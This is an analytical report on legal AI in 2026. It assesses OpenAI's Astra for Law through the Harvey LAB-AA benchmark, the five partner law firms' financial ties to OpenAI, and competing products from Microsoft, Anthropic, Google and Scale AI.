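The results for Harvey LAB-AA are much more detailed. Harvey wrote the benchmark's 120 tasks, five for each of 24 areas of law, and the independent testing company Artificial Analysis runs the models on them. In each task, the model gets a set of files and has to produce a finished document rather than answer a question. One public task is to write a report on the change-of-control and assignment clauses in a data room's contracts, which is very close to what Ropes & Gray's system is supposed to do.

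According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, three language models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade each document against a list of criteria. A task's score is the share of the three models that find every criterion satisfied. Artificial Analysis also checks the document for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source files don't support. A single hallucination serious enough to mislead a reader on a substantive point reduces the task's score to zero.

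| System, at highest effort | Score | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | $13.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Plain GPT-6 Astra, the September model, scored 8.6%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 15.0%. Astra for Law 6.2 scored 5.8 points higher than that. So a little over half of the total improvement came from the better general model, and the rest came from the legal additions.

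Those 5.8 points are equivalent to seven tasks out of 120. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be nearly 10 points. The true margin is smaller because both systems did the same tasks, but the gain from the legal additions could still be luck. The results for individual areas of law are much weaker evidence because each is based on five tasks.

The 20.8% score and the 94.4% of criteria passed describe the same documents. Most of the drafts met nearly all the criteria but missed a few. Such a draft could be very useful to a lawyer who will revise it anyway, but it is much less useful to someone who hopes to send it to a client unread, because the missing items could be anywhere.

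Astra for Law's first-place ranking also depends heavily on the hallucination check. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied more criteria than Astra for Law but had 1.68 material hallucinations per task, or about 200 across the whole test, compared with a total of about four for Astra for Law. Without the check, Muse Spark might have ranked higher. The check is sensible because an invented fact in a legal document is often worse than an omission, but it strongly rewards avoiding hallucinations, which is what OpenAI's models do best.

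### Harvey's links to OpenAI

Harvey helped make two of the three benchmarks that OpenAI cited in November, and it buys OpenAI's models for its own product. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a customer story from 23 September, quotes Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra praising the results. Harvey's head of applied research, Niko Grupen, had already called the model "a significant quality improvement" in OpenAI's launch post for it. Long before GPT-6, OpenAI's startup fund was one of Harvey's first investors, and the two companies later built a custom-trained model for case law, as OpenAI's *Harvey* describes.

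Harvey therefore has some interest in OpenAI's models looking good, but also competing interests. It has trained its own legal model from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reports that this model comes second on Harvey's own version of the benchmark. The early results also did not favour OpenAI. When the test came out in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, almost twice the score of the next best models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). That version had a single grader and no hallucination check, so its scores are not comparable with the current ones.

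Artificial Analysis also keeps its test somewhat independent of Harvey by running the models on its own software, without Harvey's custom tools. But Harvey wrote the tasks and criteria, and it helped Artificial Analysis add the hallucination check. The tasks are private, which makes it hard for developers to train models on them but also prevents outside lawyers from judging whether the criteria are reasonable.

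The commercial links are a reason to give LAB: USCL less weight than LAB-AA, which an independent company runs, but not a good reason to dismiss Astra for Law's first place.

### The story of the 41 contracts

The documents in OpenAI's case study of the legal software company Legora were financial, but the study appears to be the source of a popular story that OpenAI's model reviewed 41 contracts in minutes.

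According to the case study quoted by Artificial Lawyer, Legora's software used GPT-6 Astra for a "financial-statement tie-out", which means checking every figure in a company's draft accounts against its internal records and the previous year's accounts until everything agrees. It went through 41 documents in one run, "within minutes". Legora had planted four errors, including a £500,000 gap in the note on revenue, and the model found all four. It also repeated every check the previous model had got right and completed around 50 more.

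This is impressive, but it has little to do with contract review. Checking whether two figures in a set of accounts match is straightforward, while the danger in a contract clause may come from an unusual definition forty pages away. Artificial Lawyer noted that the test was more about numbers than complex legal text.

Four planted errors are also a small sample, since a system that catches only half of such errors would find all four about one time in sixteen. Artificial Lawyer's account does not give the number of false alarms, which would determine how much time an accountant or lawyer spent checking the results.

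GPT-6 Astra did nearly 40% better than the previous model on this financial task, but only about 3% better on average across all the tasks in Legora's own legal benchmark, which is a more informative result. The "nearly 40%" is separate from Astra for Law's 40% relative gain in the launch test, which compared different systems on different work. Legora's test took place before Astra for Law came out and involved none of the five firms.

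### From benchmarks to a law firm's work

None of these tests measures the tools the five firms and OpenAI were building. Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer depends on the firm's playbooks, and the benchmarks contain no playbooks. A score for Astra for Law also doesn't measure how well a custom tool performs, because the tool may use a different model and searches different documents.

The custom tools could do better or worse than the benchmarks suggest. It should help that a firm can narrow the job, choose good precedent agreements and tell the software exactly what its partners look for. But real matters are larger and messier. The public data room task in LAB-AA has fewer than two dozen files, while a real data room may have more than a thousand contracts. The benchmark questions are also set in advance, whereas a client may change the structure of a live deal and make much of the completed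 analysis irrelevant.

The scores also lack a human comparison. OpenAI compared Astra for Law only with its own plain model, so the test doesn't show whether a junior associate with the same time limit and marking rule would have scored above or below Astra's 54%. An earlier Vals AI study, *VLAIR*, compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with a group of lawyers, but its 200 US research questions were different from the 200 in OpenAI's launch test.

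None of the five firms appears to have published a measured result for Astra for Law or its own tool. Ropes & Gray's "hours instead of days" is only an aim. A firm could publish useful figures, such as how many issues its lawyers added to the software's last hundred reports, without revealing client secrets. For now, the best evidence on the custom tools is indirect. It suggests that they can produce good first drafts that still need a full review.

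### The errors in a Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Such a review failed publicly at Sullivan & Cromwell in April 2026. The firm's emergency motion in a bankruptcy case contained AI-generated hallucinations, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell*, a short profile by The Legal AI Index. The profile is a thin source because it does not name the case or describe the errors.

It also does not name the AI tool behind them. The profile lists AIDA, a tool the firm built with the company LAER AI to help with discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial), but does not connect it with the motion. Astra for Law came out five months later, so the incident is not evidence about that product. Nothing links the incident to the firm's agreement analyzer either, which reviews contracts and does not write court filings.

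Newer models seem to invent much less, at least when they work from documents they are given. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task on LAB-AA, or about one in every 33 documents. At that rate, a firm that produces 1,000 such documents a year would still have about 30 serious errors for its lawyers to catch. They are most likely to miss one in an emergency motion, because they may have only a few hours to write, check and file it.

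## What have the firms said, and what ties do they have to OpenAI?

The five firms seem to have said little in public about their work with OpenAI, and most of it is promotional. They also have business reasons to be polite. Sullivan & Cromwell, Cooley, Latham and Wachtell have represented OpenAI. Ropes & Gray represented investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI set up to build software for individual customers.

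### What the firms have claimed

Reuters' launch report quotes none of the five firms. A week later, Sugue quoted Julie Jones, the chair of Ropes & Gray. Her comment reads like a prepared statement and makes several claims in a few lines.

| Subject | Jones's words | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | "faster execution" | Time from the opening of the data room to a report that lawyers have checked |
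| Quality | "sharper analysis" | Important issues missed with the tool and without it |
| Lawyers' judgment | "Our clients rely on us for judgment" | How often senior lawyers overrule the tool, and who turns out to be right |
| Client benefit | "the industry-leading counsel they expect" | Prices renegotiated or bad deals avoided because of an early finding |

The line about judgment describes the firm rather than the software. The other lines describe what Ropes & Gray hopes to get from a system that was still in development.

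Jones did not mention fees in the statement. In the earlier due diligence example, lawyers spent 300 hours reading contracts, which would cost the client $270,000 at $900 an hour. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for time they actually spend, so if software cut the reading to 60 hours, a client paying by the hour would save $216,000. The firm would lose the same amount unless it found other work for its lawyers. Under a fixed fee, the firm would keep the saving, so the value of "faster execution" to a client depends on the contract.

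The statement doesn't cover junior lawyers either, although they do much of the reading that the tool is supposed to speed up.

Sullivan & Cromwell has announced a tool "built" with OpenAI, which goes further than describing a plan. John Savva, the partner who discussed the agreement analyzer with Bloomberg Law, is a corporate lawyer in California who, according to the firm, has advised clients in fields from biotechnology to banking. A deal lawyer is better placed than a technology manager to judge whether a redline is good, though a partner also benefits from the firm's success. It is unclear whether Savva gave any figures for the tool's use or accuracy.

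Two firms have made at least three statements: Jones's plan, Sullivan & Cromwell's announcement of a finished tool, and Savva's interview. None is known to include a measured result.

The public account of what Cooley, Latham and Wachtell did comes mainly from OpenAI. Cooley wrote about OpenAI in May, four months before the launch of Astra for Law, but as its lawyer. In a notice about the Deployment Company, the firm described the venture as helping organisations build "AI systems they can rely on every day across their most important work". Sullivan & Cromwell similarly calls OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft "novel and highly impactful" on its AI practice page. Law firms routinely write this way about clients' deals, so neither phrase should be read as a firm's assessment of software it had tested.

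### Figures from another law firm

In a customer story about Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian corporate law firm that is not one of the five, OpenAI reports that 87% of the firm's lawyers and staff with ChatGPT access actively use it, more than twice the usual rate for the firm's other tools. OpenAI also reports that one recruitment research task now takes 20 minutes instead of about four hours, and that selected checks on conflicts of interest and clients' identities take five minutes instead of three to eight hours.

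These figures are more useful than "sharper analysis", but they are incomplete. The recruitment task saves three hours and 40 minutes each time, which adds up to 44 hours a year if someone does it once a month and about 840 if someone does it every working day. The 87% covers only people with access, who could be the whole firm or a group of enthusiasts. The time savings also don't account for mistakes, and the firm could lose a client if a five-minute conflict check misses a conflict.

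None of the tasks involves the kind of legal judgment that Jones described, so Gilbert + Tobin's numbers are poor evidence about the five firms' tools. But the numbers do show that a law firm can publish figures without revealing client secrets.

### A more reserved view from Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters, one of OpenAI's partners, was bringing information from HighQ, its software for sharing files and managing matters, into ChatGPT. It was also previewing a connection to its own legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal. Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, said of the launch in a statement for Riley's publication that "the value is not in connectivity alone", and that lawyers also need reliable information, the context of the matter, specialised legal software and governance.

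Hron's remark, if anything, supports the five firms' work rather than criticising it, because a custom tool supplies some of the context that a plain connection lacks. It is also a sales argument, because Thomson Reuters would like to supply the missing parts itself. OpenAI agrees that a general model is not enough for legal work, or it would not have built a legal index, so the two companies disagree mostly about whose additions lawyers should buy.

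### Legal work for OpenAI

Wachtell represented OpenAI when SoftBank pledged to invest $40 billion in the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wachtell, Sullivan & Cromwell, MoFo Get AI Giants' Deal Work* (2025). The next year it advised OpenAI on a funding round in which Amazon put in $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to *Wachtell Lipton Steers OpenAI On $110B Amazon-Led Funding* (Barbarino, 2026). By the end of March the round had grown from $110 billion to $122 billion, according to Bloomberg Law. OpenAI's reported value rose from $730 billion to $852 billion over the same weeks, an increase equal to the amount raised.

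The firm is also defending OpenAI, through its partner William Savitt, against a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Expands Roster of Top Law Firms for High-stakes Lawsuits, Deals*.

Sullivan & Cromwell lists eleven pieces of work for OpenAI, most of them contracts for computing power, whereas Wachtell mainly helps OpenAI raise money. Sullivan & Cromwell's list includes a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business and a deal with AMD for six gigawatts of chips. The firm's *OpenAI and Microsoft Reach Deal for Next Chapter of Landmark Partnership* (2025) describes an agreement it also advised on, under which OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

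Cooley named eleven lawyers as leaders of the team that advised OpenAI on forming the Deployment Company. The firm also advised on the agreement to buy Tomoro. The Law Reporters, citing the technology news site The Information, says OpenAI chose Cooley and Wachtell to prepare its initial public offering. It adds that neither firm immediately responded to requests for comment. If the report is right, Cooley could use GO Public to help draft OpenAI's Form S-1, though there is no sign yet that it has.

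Latham has defended OpenAI in *The New York Times*' copyright case, in which a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations. The firm's litigators may have learned from the case what OpenAI stores in practice, which would be useful for Latham's project on confidentiality. But different lawyers may have worked on the case and the project.

Ropes & Gray's tie is less direct. Its clients invested in the Deployment Company, and Cooley probably represented OpenAI in that deal. Those investors make money if more organisations pay for custom AI software, and a famous law firm's praise for such software is good advertising. This would be true even if the engineers who worked with Ropes & Gray came from another part of OpenAI.

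### Work for OpenAI's competitors

Some of the firms also act for companies that compete with OpenAI. In 2025 Sullivan & Cromwell advised Musk, xAI and the social network X on the companies' merger. The next year it advised xAI on its $250 billion acquisition by SpaceX. Its clients also include Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and Broadcom, which it represented in a chip deal with OpenAI. Latham has defended Anthropic against music publishers who accused it of infringing their copyright.

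Large law firms often act for competitors, with the clients' consent where the rules require it. These relationships make it less likely that either firm would praise OpenAI just to keep it as a client, because too much praise could annoy clients that compete with it.

They also create a problem for the custom tools. Suppose Sullivan & Cromwell wants its agreement analyzer to review contracts for computing power. The contracts the firm negotiated for xAI would be excellent examples, since few law firms have seen so many deals of that size. But OpenAI's engineers helped build the analyzer, and engineers normally test software on real documents. If those documents included xAI's contracts, an OpenAI employee could learn what a competitor pays for computing power.

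Nothing suggests that this happened, and the firm can prevent it fairly easily. The analyzer searches only selected precedents, so the firm can leave out all of OpenAI competitors' contracts. The engineers could also test the software on invented agreements and let the firm's staff add the real ones later. Either method makes the tool somewhat worse at the deals for which the firm has the best precedents. A client such as xAI might reasonably ask which method the firm chose.

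### Did the ties get the firms chosen?

OpenAI may have picked these firms partly because it already knew them. Its in-house lawyers would know which partners were interested in AI, and negotiating access to confidential files is easier with a firm that has already kept OpenAI's secrets.

But some overlap is likely anyway, because OpenAI hires prestigious corporate law firms for its deals and would want the same sort of firm to recommend its legal software. If ten out of 20 such firms had worked for OpenAI, a random choice of five would include at least four of those ten about 15% of the time. The real proportion is unknown, but the overlap alone is not strong evidence of favouritism.

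Legal work for OpenAI probably helped a firm get chosen, but it seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient. Ropes & Gray is among the five, although its known tie is to investors. Morrison & Foerster has defended OpenAI in court but is not on Reuters' list. That list may be incomplete, so the firm could have taken part without OpenAI publicising it.

### How much weight does the praise deserve?

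The size of the incentive is hard to judge because OpenAI's legal spending is private. The company did not immediately respond when asked about it, according to The Law Reporters. The same fees would matter more to some firms than others. In 2024, Latham's revenue was about $7 billion and Wachtell's a little over $1 billion. If OpenAI paid each of them $50 million a year, that would be less than 1% of Latham's revenue but about 4% of Wachtell's.

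Knowing who paid for the custom tools would help in judging the firms' praise, but Ropes & Gray has not disclosed the financial terms of its project. A firm that pays the full cost of OpenAI's engineers presumably expects the tool to be worth it, and its decision to keep paying would be better evidence of the tool's value than anything its chair says. If OpenAI provided the engineers free or at a discount, the firm risked little by agreeing, and it may have agreed to give a favourable quotation in return.

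A firm risks its reputation by recommending a bad tool. Clients who hear that AI improves the firm's work will remember that claim when the work contains an obvious mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell and Latham have both been embarrassed by this kind of mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell's was in the bankruptcy filing in April 2026. A year earlier, a Latham lawyer on the Anthropic case had to explain that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had put the wrong title and authors in a citation.

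This risk is a good reason to believe specific claims, but not much reason to believe vague ones. If Ropes & Gray announced that its tool had found 95% of the important issues in 50 completed deals, a client could ask to see the test, and a false number would humiliate the firm. Nobody can prove a claim of "sharper analysis" false. American lawyers also must not make misleading statements about their services, and Sullivan & Cromwell labels its website as attorney advertising, but that rule is hard to apply to a statement about a goal. So the public praise is weak evidence that the tools work, mainly because it is vague, and would be even if the firms had no ties to OpenAI.

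The ties matter more when a firm gives advice. Sullivan & Cromwell advises companies on adopting AI and on the policies they need for it. A bank might ask the firm whether the bank's contract with OpenAI gives enough protection, or whether Anthropic's terms are better. The firm has negotiated for OpenAI, uses a tool built with OpenAI's help and may want more of both kinds of work. Its advice could still be excellent, and the bank might have chosen it for its knowledge of OpenAI. But under the American Bar Association's model rules, it would need the bank's informed consent if there were a significant risk that the firm's other interests would limit its advice.

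The same model rules restrict business deals between lawyers and their clients. The terms must be fair and in writing, and the client must have the chance to consult another lawyer before consenting. Products that the client generally sells to others are exempt, so a firm can buy ChatGPT Enterprise from OpenAI without meeting these conditions. A tool that the firm and OpenAI develop together fits the exemption less well, especially if they share the rights to it. OpenAI could easily satisfy the conditions, since it has plenty of lawyers of its own. The rule protects OpenAI as the client, and it does not require a firm that praises the tool to tell the public about the relationship.

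OpenAI's stock market listing would reveal a little more. A registration statement normally estimates the legal fees for the offering. It must also disclose any interest in the company worth more than $50,000 held by lawyers named in the prospectus. That rule could apply to Cooley, whose partners have long invested in clients through a fund called GC&H Investments, though it is unclear whether the fund owns OpenAI shares. The fee estimate would cover only the offering, so OpenAI could still keep its other payments to the firms private.

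## Did early access give these firms an advantage?

Early access to Astra for Law probably gave the first firms little lasting advantage, because other firms could ask for the product two months later. The firms' custom tools are harder to match because they draw on each firm's own contracts and its lawyers' preferences. But rivals can build such tools too, with or without OpenAI.

### The opening in November

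On 17 November 2026, 61 days after the launch, OpenAI began letting every ChatGPT Enterprise customer request access to Astra for Law. Customers still have to ask, so OpenAI may be able to decide who gets the product and how soon. A firm whose lawyers use a cheaper ChatGPT plan would have to move to Enterprise first.

Many of the five firms' clients have their own legal departments, and any client with ChatGPT Enterprise can now request the same product as its lawyers.

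At launch, OpenAI promised Harvey, Legora and other software companies that use its API a version of Astra for Law to build on, but it is unclear whether they have it yet. Artificial Analysis ran the November update on its own software, which suggests that at least some outsiders can send requests to it directly, though a tester might get that access well before paying customers do.

The firms that waited missed less than two months of early access might imply, because they can start with the November version, which does better on legal documents than the one the early firms used. The early firms did get practice, and their lawyers may know which questions the product answers badly and which associates trust it too much. Some of that knowledge will have gone out of date with the update.

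### What rivals can't easily copy

The best argument for a lasting advantage is that a firm's records are private. Any firm can pay for GPT-6 Astra, but other firms don't have Sullivan & Cromwell's playbooks and old drafts. Sullivan & Cromwell had those records long before it had the agreement analyzer, but the tool lets more of its teams use them. Without it, a partner who remembers an unusual concession from 2019 can help only the teams that think to ask.

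Custom tools favour firms that have done many similar deals. Suppose a client buying a hospital software company asks how often sellers accept unlimited liability for data breaches. A firm that has handled 40 such purchases can get a useful answer from its tool, while a firm that has handled four has only a few examples. Custom tools may therefore do more to widen large firms' existing leads than to create new ones.

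The benefit probably differs among the five firms. Sullivan & Cromwell's negotiated contracts are mostly private, but Cooley's tool drafts S-1s, which companies file publicly. A rival can download thousands of them from EDGAR, the SEC's online database, along with many of the SEC staff's comments. Cooley's private material is the earlier drafts and its lawyers' reasons for changing them.

If Latham's work on ethical walls improves ChatGPT for everyone, its competitors get the improvement without doing the work. Latham might still be ready to use it sooner, and the design might suit its own systems better.

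Engineers' time matters too, because few people can both build this kind of software and work well with lawyers. Its most lasting result may be a good set of tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, a firm that had already marked the dangerous clauses in 50 old contracts could quickly check whether the new model improved its tool. It could also run the same contracts through a model from Anthropic or Google, which would make it easier to leave OpenAI. But a firm could make such a set without OpenAI's engineers if its senior lawyers were willing to spend weeks rereading old contracts.

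### Ownership and exclusivity

Ropes & Gray calls its diligence system proprietary. That could mean the firm owns the software, or only that the software contains the firm's own methods. How long any advantage lasts could depend on the ownership and exclusivity terms in the firms' contracts with OpenAI, which are private.

Even if a firm owned all of its tool's code, OpenAI's engineers could build something similar for a competitor. They would have to leave the firm's documents behind, but they would remember which designs failed. Software contracts often contain a "residuals" clause, which lets a supplier's staff reuse general knowledge they remember from a project.

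An exclusivity clause could prevent this, for example by barring OpenAI from building another IPO drafting tool for a year. OpenAI would have to turn away customers to honour it, and it seems to want more customers, since its launch announcement had a section headed "Build with us". A firm that paid little for the engineers would have had little bargaining power to ask for such a clause.

### Reaching the model through Harvey and Legora

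A firm doesn't need a relationship with OpenAI to use its models. According to OpenAI, Harvey was using GPT-6 Astra through the API by 23 September, six days after Astra for Law launched. Harvey's customers got the general model without OpenAI's legal index and instructions. Harvey adds its own material, including case law research and the law firm's documents.

Harvey also has a "memory panel" in which lawyers record their preferences, such as using numbered lists, looking in EDGAR first or colour-coding issues by priority. This gives a firm a modest version of a custom tool without a visit from an engineer. These examples concern a document's format and where to look for information. A playbook goes further by recording what a client should accept or refuse.

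If OpenAI releases the API version of Astra for Law, Harvey and Legora could offer the legal configuration to hundreds of firms at once.

Firms can also connect ChatGPT to their own files without a custom project. Ambrogi lists a plugin from DeepJudge, a legal search company, that searches a firm's internal documents and retrieves their contents. In the earlier example of the property law firm, such a plugin could find the old leases, but the partners would still have to pick the forty good ones.

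The model itself is a poor basis for a lasting lead. A few days after GPT-6 Astra's release, Artificial Lawyer predicted that another company would soon release a slightly better model, and then another would follow. By early November, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic did much better than plain GPT-6 Astra on legal research questions.

### Competing legal products

OpenAI was the third large AI company to release a legal product in 2026, and Microsoft became the fourth on 15 October. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes all four as following "essentially the same model". Each combines legal skills or agents with connections to the specialist software that lawyers already use.

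| Company | Product | Launch in 2026 | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude for Legal | May | More than 20 connectors to legal software and 12 plugins for practice areas |
| Google | Gemini Enterprise for Legal | August | AI agents that can search CourtListener's case law and court filings |
| OpenAI | Astra for Law | September | GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and instructions |
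| Microsoft | Copilot for Legal | October | More than 20 legal skills in Word and in Cowork, Microsoft's workspace for AI agents |

Microsoft's product is the closest to Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer. It compares agreements with a firm's playbooks, proposes tracked changes in Word and drafts from approved precedents in the firm's SharePoint files. Copilot customers worldwide could use it from the first day. Microsoft also planned to preview a Word feature for moving between defined terms and their definitions. In the earlier warehouse software contract, the feature would take a lawyer from section 14 to the definition of "Losses", but they would still have to see why the definition was dangerous.

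An earlier version of the contract tool had been available to some customers since April. Microsoft reported that more than 1,800 users had generated nearly 100,000 edits with it and kept about seven in ten. Each user averaged about 55 edits in six months, or two a week. One heavily negotiated contract can need more than that, so many of these users were probably trying the tool out. The share of edits kept also doesn't show how many problems the tool missed. Microsoft released no results from an independent legal benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether its product is as good as a custom tool or only does the same kind of job.

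The court opinions in Astra for Law's index are no advantage either, because two other products offered access to CourtListener's records before Astra for Law arrived. In May, Ambrogi's blog LawSites reported that anyone with a free CourtListener account could search those records from Anthropic's Claude. Google's legal product offered the same connection from 25 August, according to Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026).

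Thomson Reuters has material that is much harder to obtain. Its assistant, CoCounsel Legal, draws on 1.9 billion documents from Westlaw and Practical Law, its library of guidance for lawyers. It also uses 1.4 billion signals from KeyCite, which warns lawyers when later decisions have weakened a case. These warnings could help with conflicting authorities, the part of legal research where AI models did worst in Vals AI's tests. The company connected CoCounsel Legal to Claude in May and was rebuilding it with Anthropic's software for making agents. Thomson Reuters also has its own model, Thomson 1.0, which is built on open-source technology, according to Reuters.

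A large firm can buy several of these products, and many already subscribe to Westlaw. Clyde & Co, an international law firm, has decided to give everyone at the firm a premium Copilot licence. So the five firms' connection to OpenAI probably makes little difference for ordinary research and first drafts.

### Simpson Thacher's tool from Scale AI

Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, a New York firm known for setting up private equity funds, went to Scale AI instead of OpenAI for its custom software. Scale AI became known for preparing data to train AI models and now also builds software for businesses. It announced the partnership in *Simpson Thacher + Scale* (2026) on 3 December, 11 weeks after OpenAI's launch.

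The first tool is for side letters, in which individual investors in a fund negotiate their own terms. A single fund can have several hundred, and associates currently search old deals by hand to see what each investor received before. The tool searches a bank of earlier provisions and drafts new ones, using the firm's negotiation history and its lawyers' methods for choosing a precedent. Associates then revise the draft.

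The history matters because a concession to one investor can become available to others. Many side letters contain a "most favoured nation" clause, which lets an investor claim certain terms that the fund gave to other investors. Suppose a pension fund with $50 million invested wants a fee discount of 0.25 percentage points, which would cost the investment manager $125,000 a year. If 40 investors of that size could claim the discount, it would cost $5 million a year. A tool that simply copied the pension fund's last letter could make an expensive mistake.

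This is strong evidence that the five firms have nothing only OpenAI can provide. Simpson Thacher's tool is to run inside the firm's secure environment and enforce ethical walls and clients' refusals of AI. Latham's project with OpenAI also deals with these restrictions. Scale AI is testing Simpson Thacher's tool on provisions from the firm's own documents, using answers the firm's lawyers have verified, and repeats the tests after every update. Simpson Thacher will therefore have a test set that could remain useful after any one model is replaced.

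The tool is still in development, though, and Scale AI is describing its own work. Its early estimate is that the tool saves up to 50% of the time needed for a first draft. If each of 300 letters took two hours to draft, the firm would save at most 300 hours, and negotiating the letters would take as long as before. Clients who pay by the hour should get that saving, but under a fixed fee the firm could use it to undercut a competitor such as Ropes & Gray.

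Scale AI did not announce who will own the software or whether it is allowed to build a similar tool for another firm. Simpson Thacher could therefore face the same problem as OpenAI's partners if Scale AI uses what it learned to help other firms.

### A&O Shearman's $1.1 billion

A&O Shearman, an international firm formed by a merger in 2024, plans to invest $1.1 billion in AI over five years to change how it delivers legal services, according to Law360's *A&O Shearman Pledges $1.1B To AI Buildout Led By Lawyers*. That is likely far more than a single custom tool would cost, and it averages $220 million a year, or roughly 6% of the firm's annual revenue.

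Half of this would pay for 275 engineers at $400,000 each, nearly twice the staff that OpenAI's Deployment Company gained by buying Tomoro. A firm with that much money doesn't need OpenAI to choose it as a partner. But the total may include software licences and salaries that the firm would have paid anyway, and money alone won't persuade busy partners to write down their negotiating rules.

### Would clients notice?

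Even a good tool gives a firm an advantage only if it offers clients something they can't get elsewhere. In contract negotiations, that advantage may shrink as more firms use similar software. If only Sullivan & Cromwell can reliably find a definition that defeats a liability limit, its clients avoid losses that other firms' clients suffer. Once lawyers on both sides can find it, contracts should contain fewer such definitions, but neither firm has an advantage over the other.

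Speed works the same way in an auction for a company. If Ropes & Gray can show a private equity fund the main risks on the first day, the fund can negotiate with the seller while other bidders are still reading the documents. That could win the fund the deal, and it might well hire the firm again. Once the other bidders' lawyers can do the same, the seller may shorten the auction, for example from ten days to five.

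Clients could also do more of the work themselves. Microsoft's legal department uses Copilot to review contracts, and one of its lawyers said the tool can often cut a first review that might take an hour to several minutes. Microsoft sells Copilot, so the figure is promotional. But if other legal departments get similar results, they may stop sending routine contracts to outside firms, including those with the best tools.
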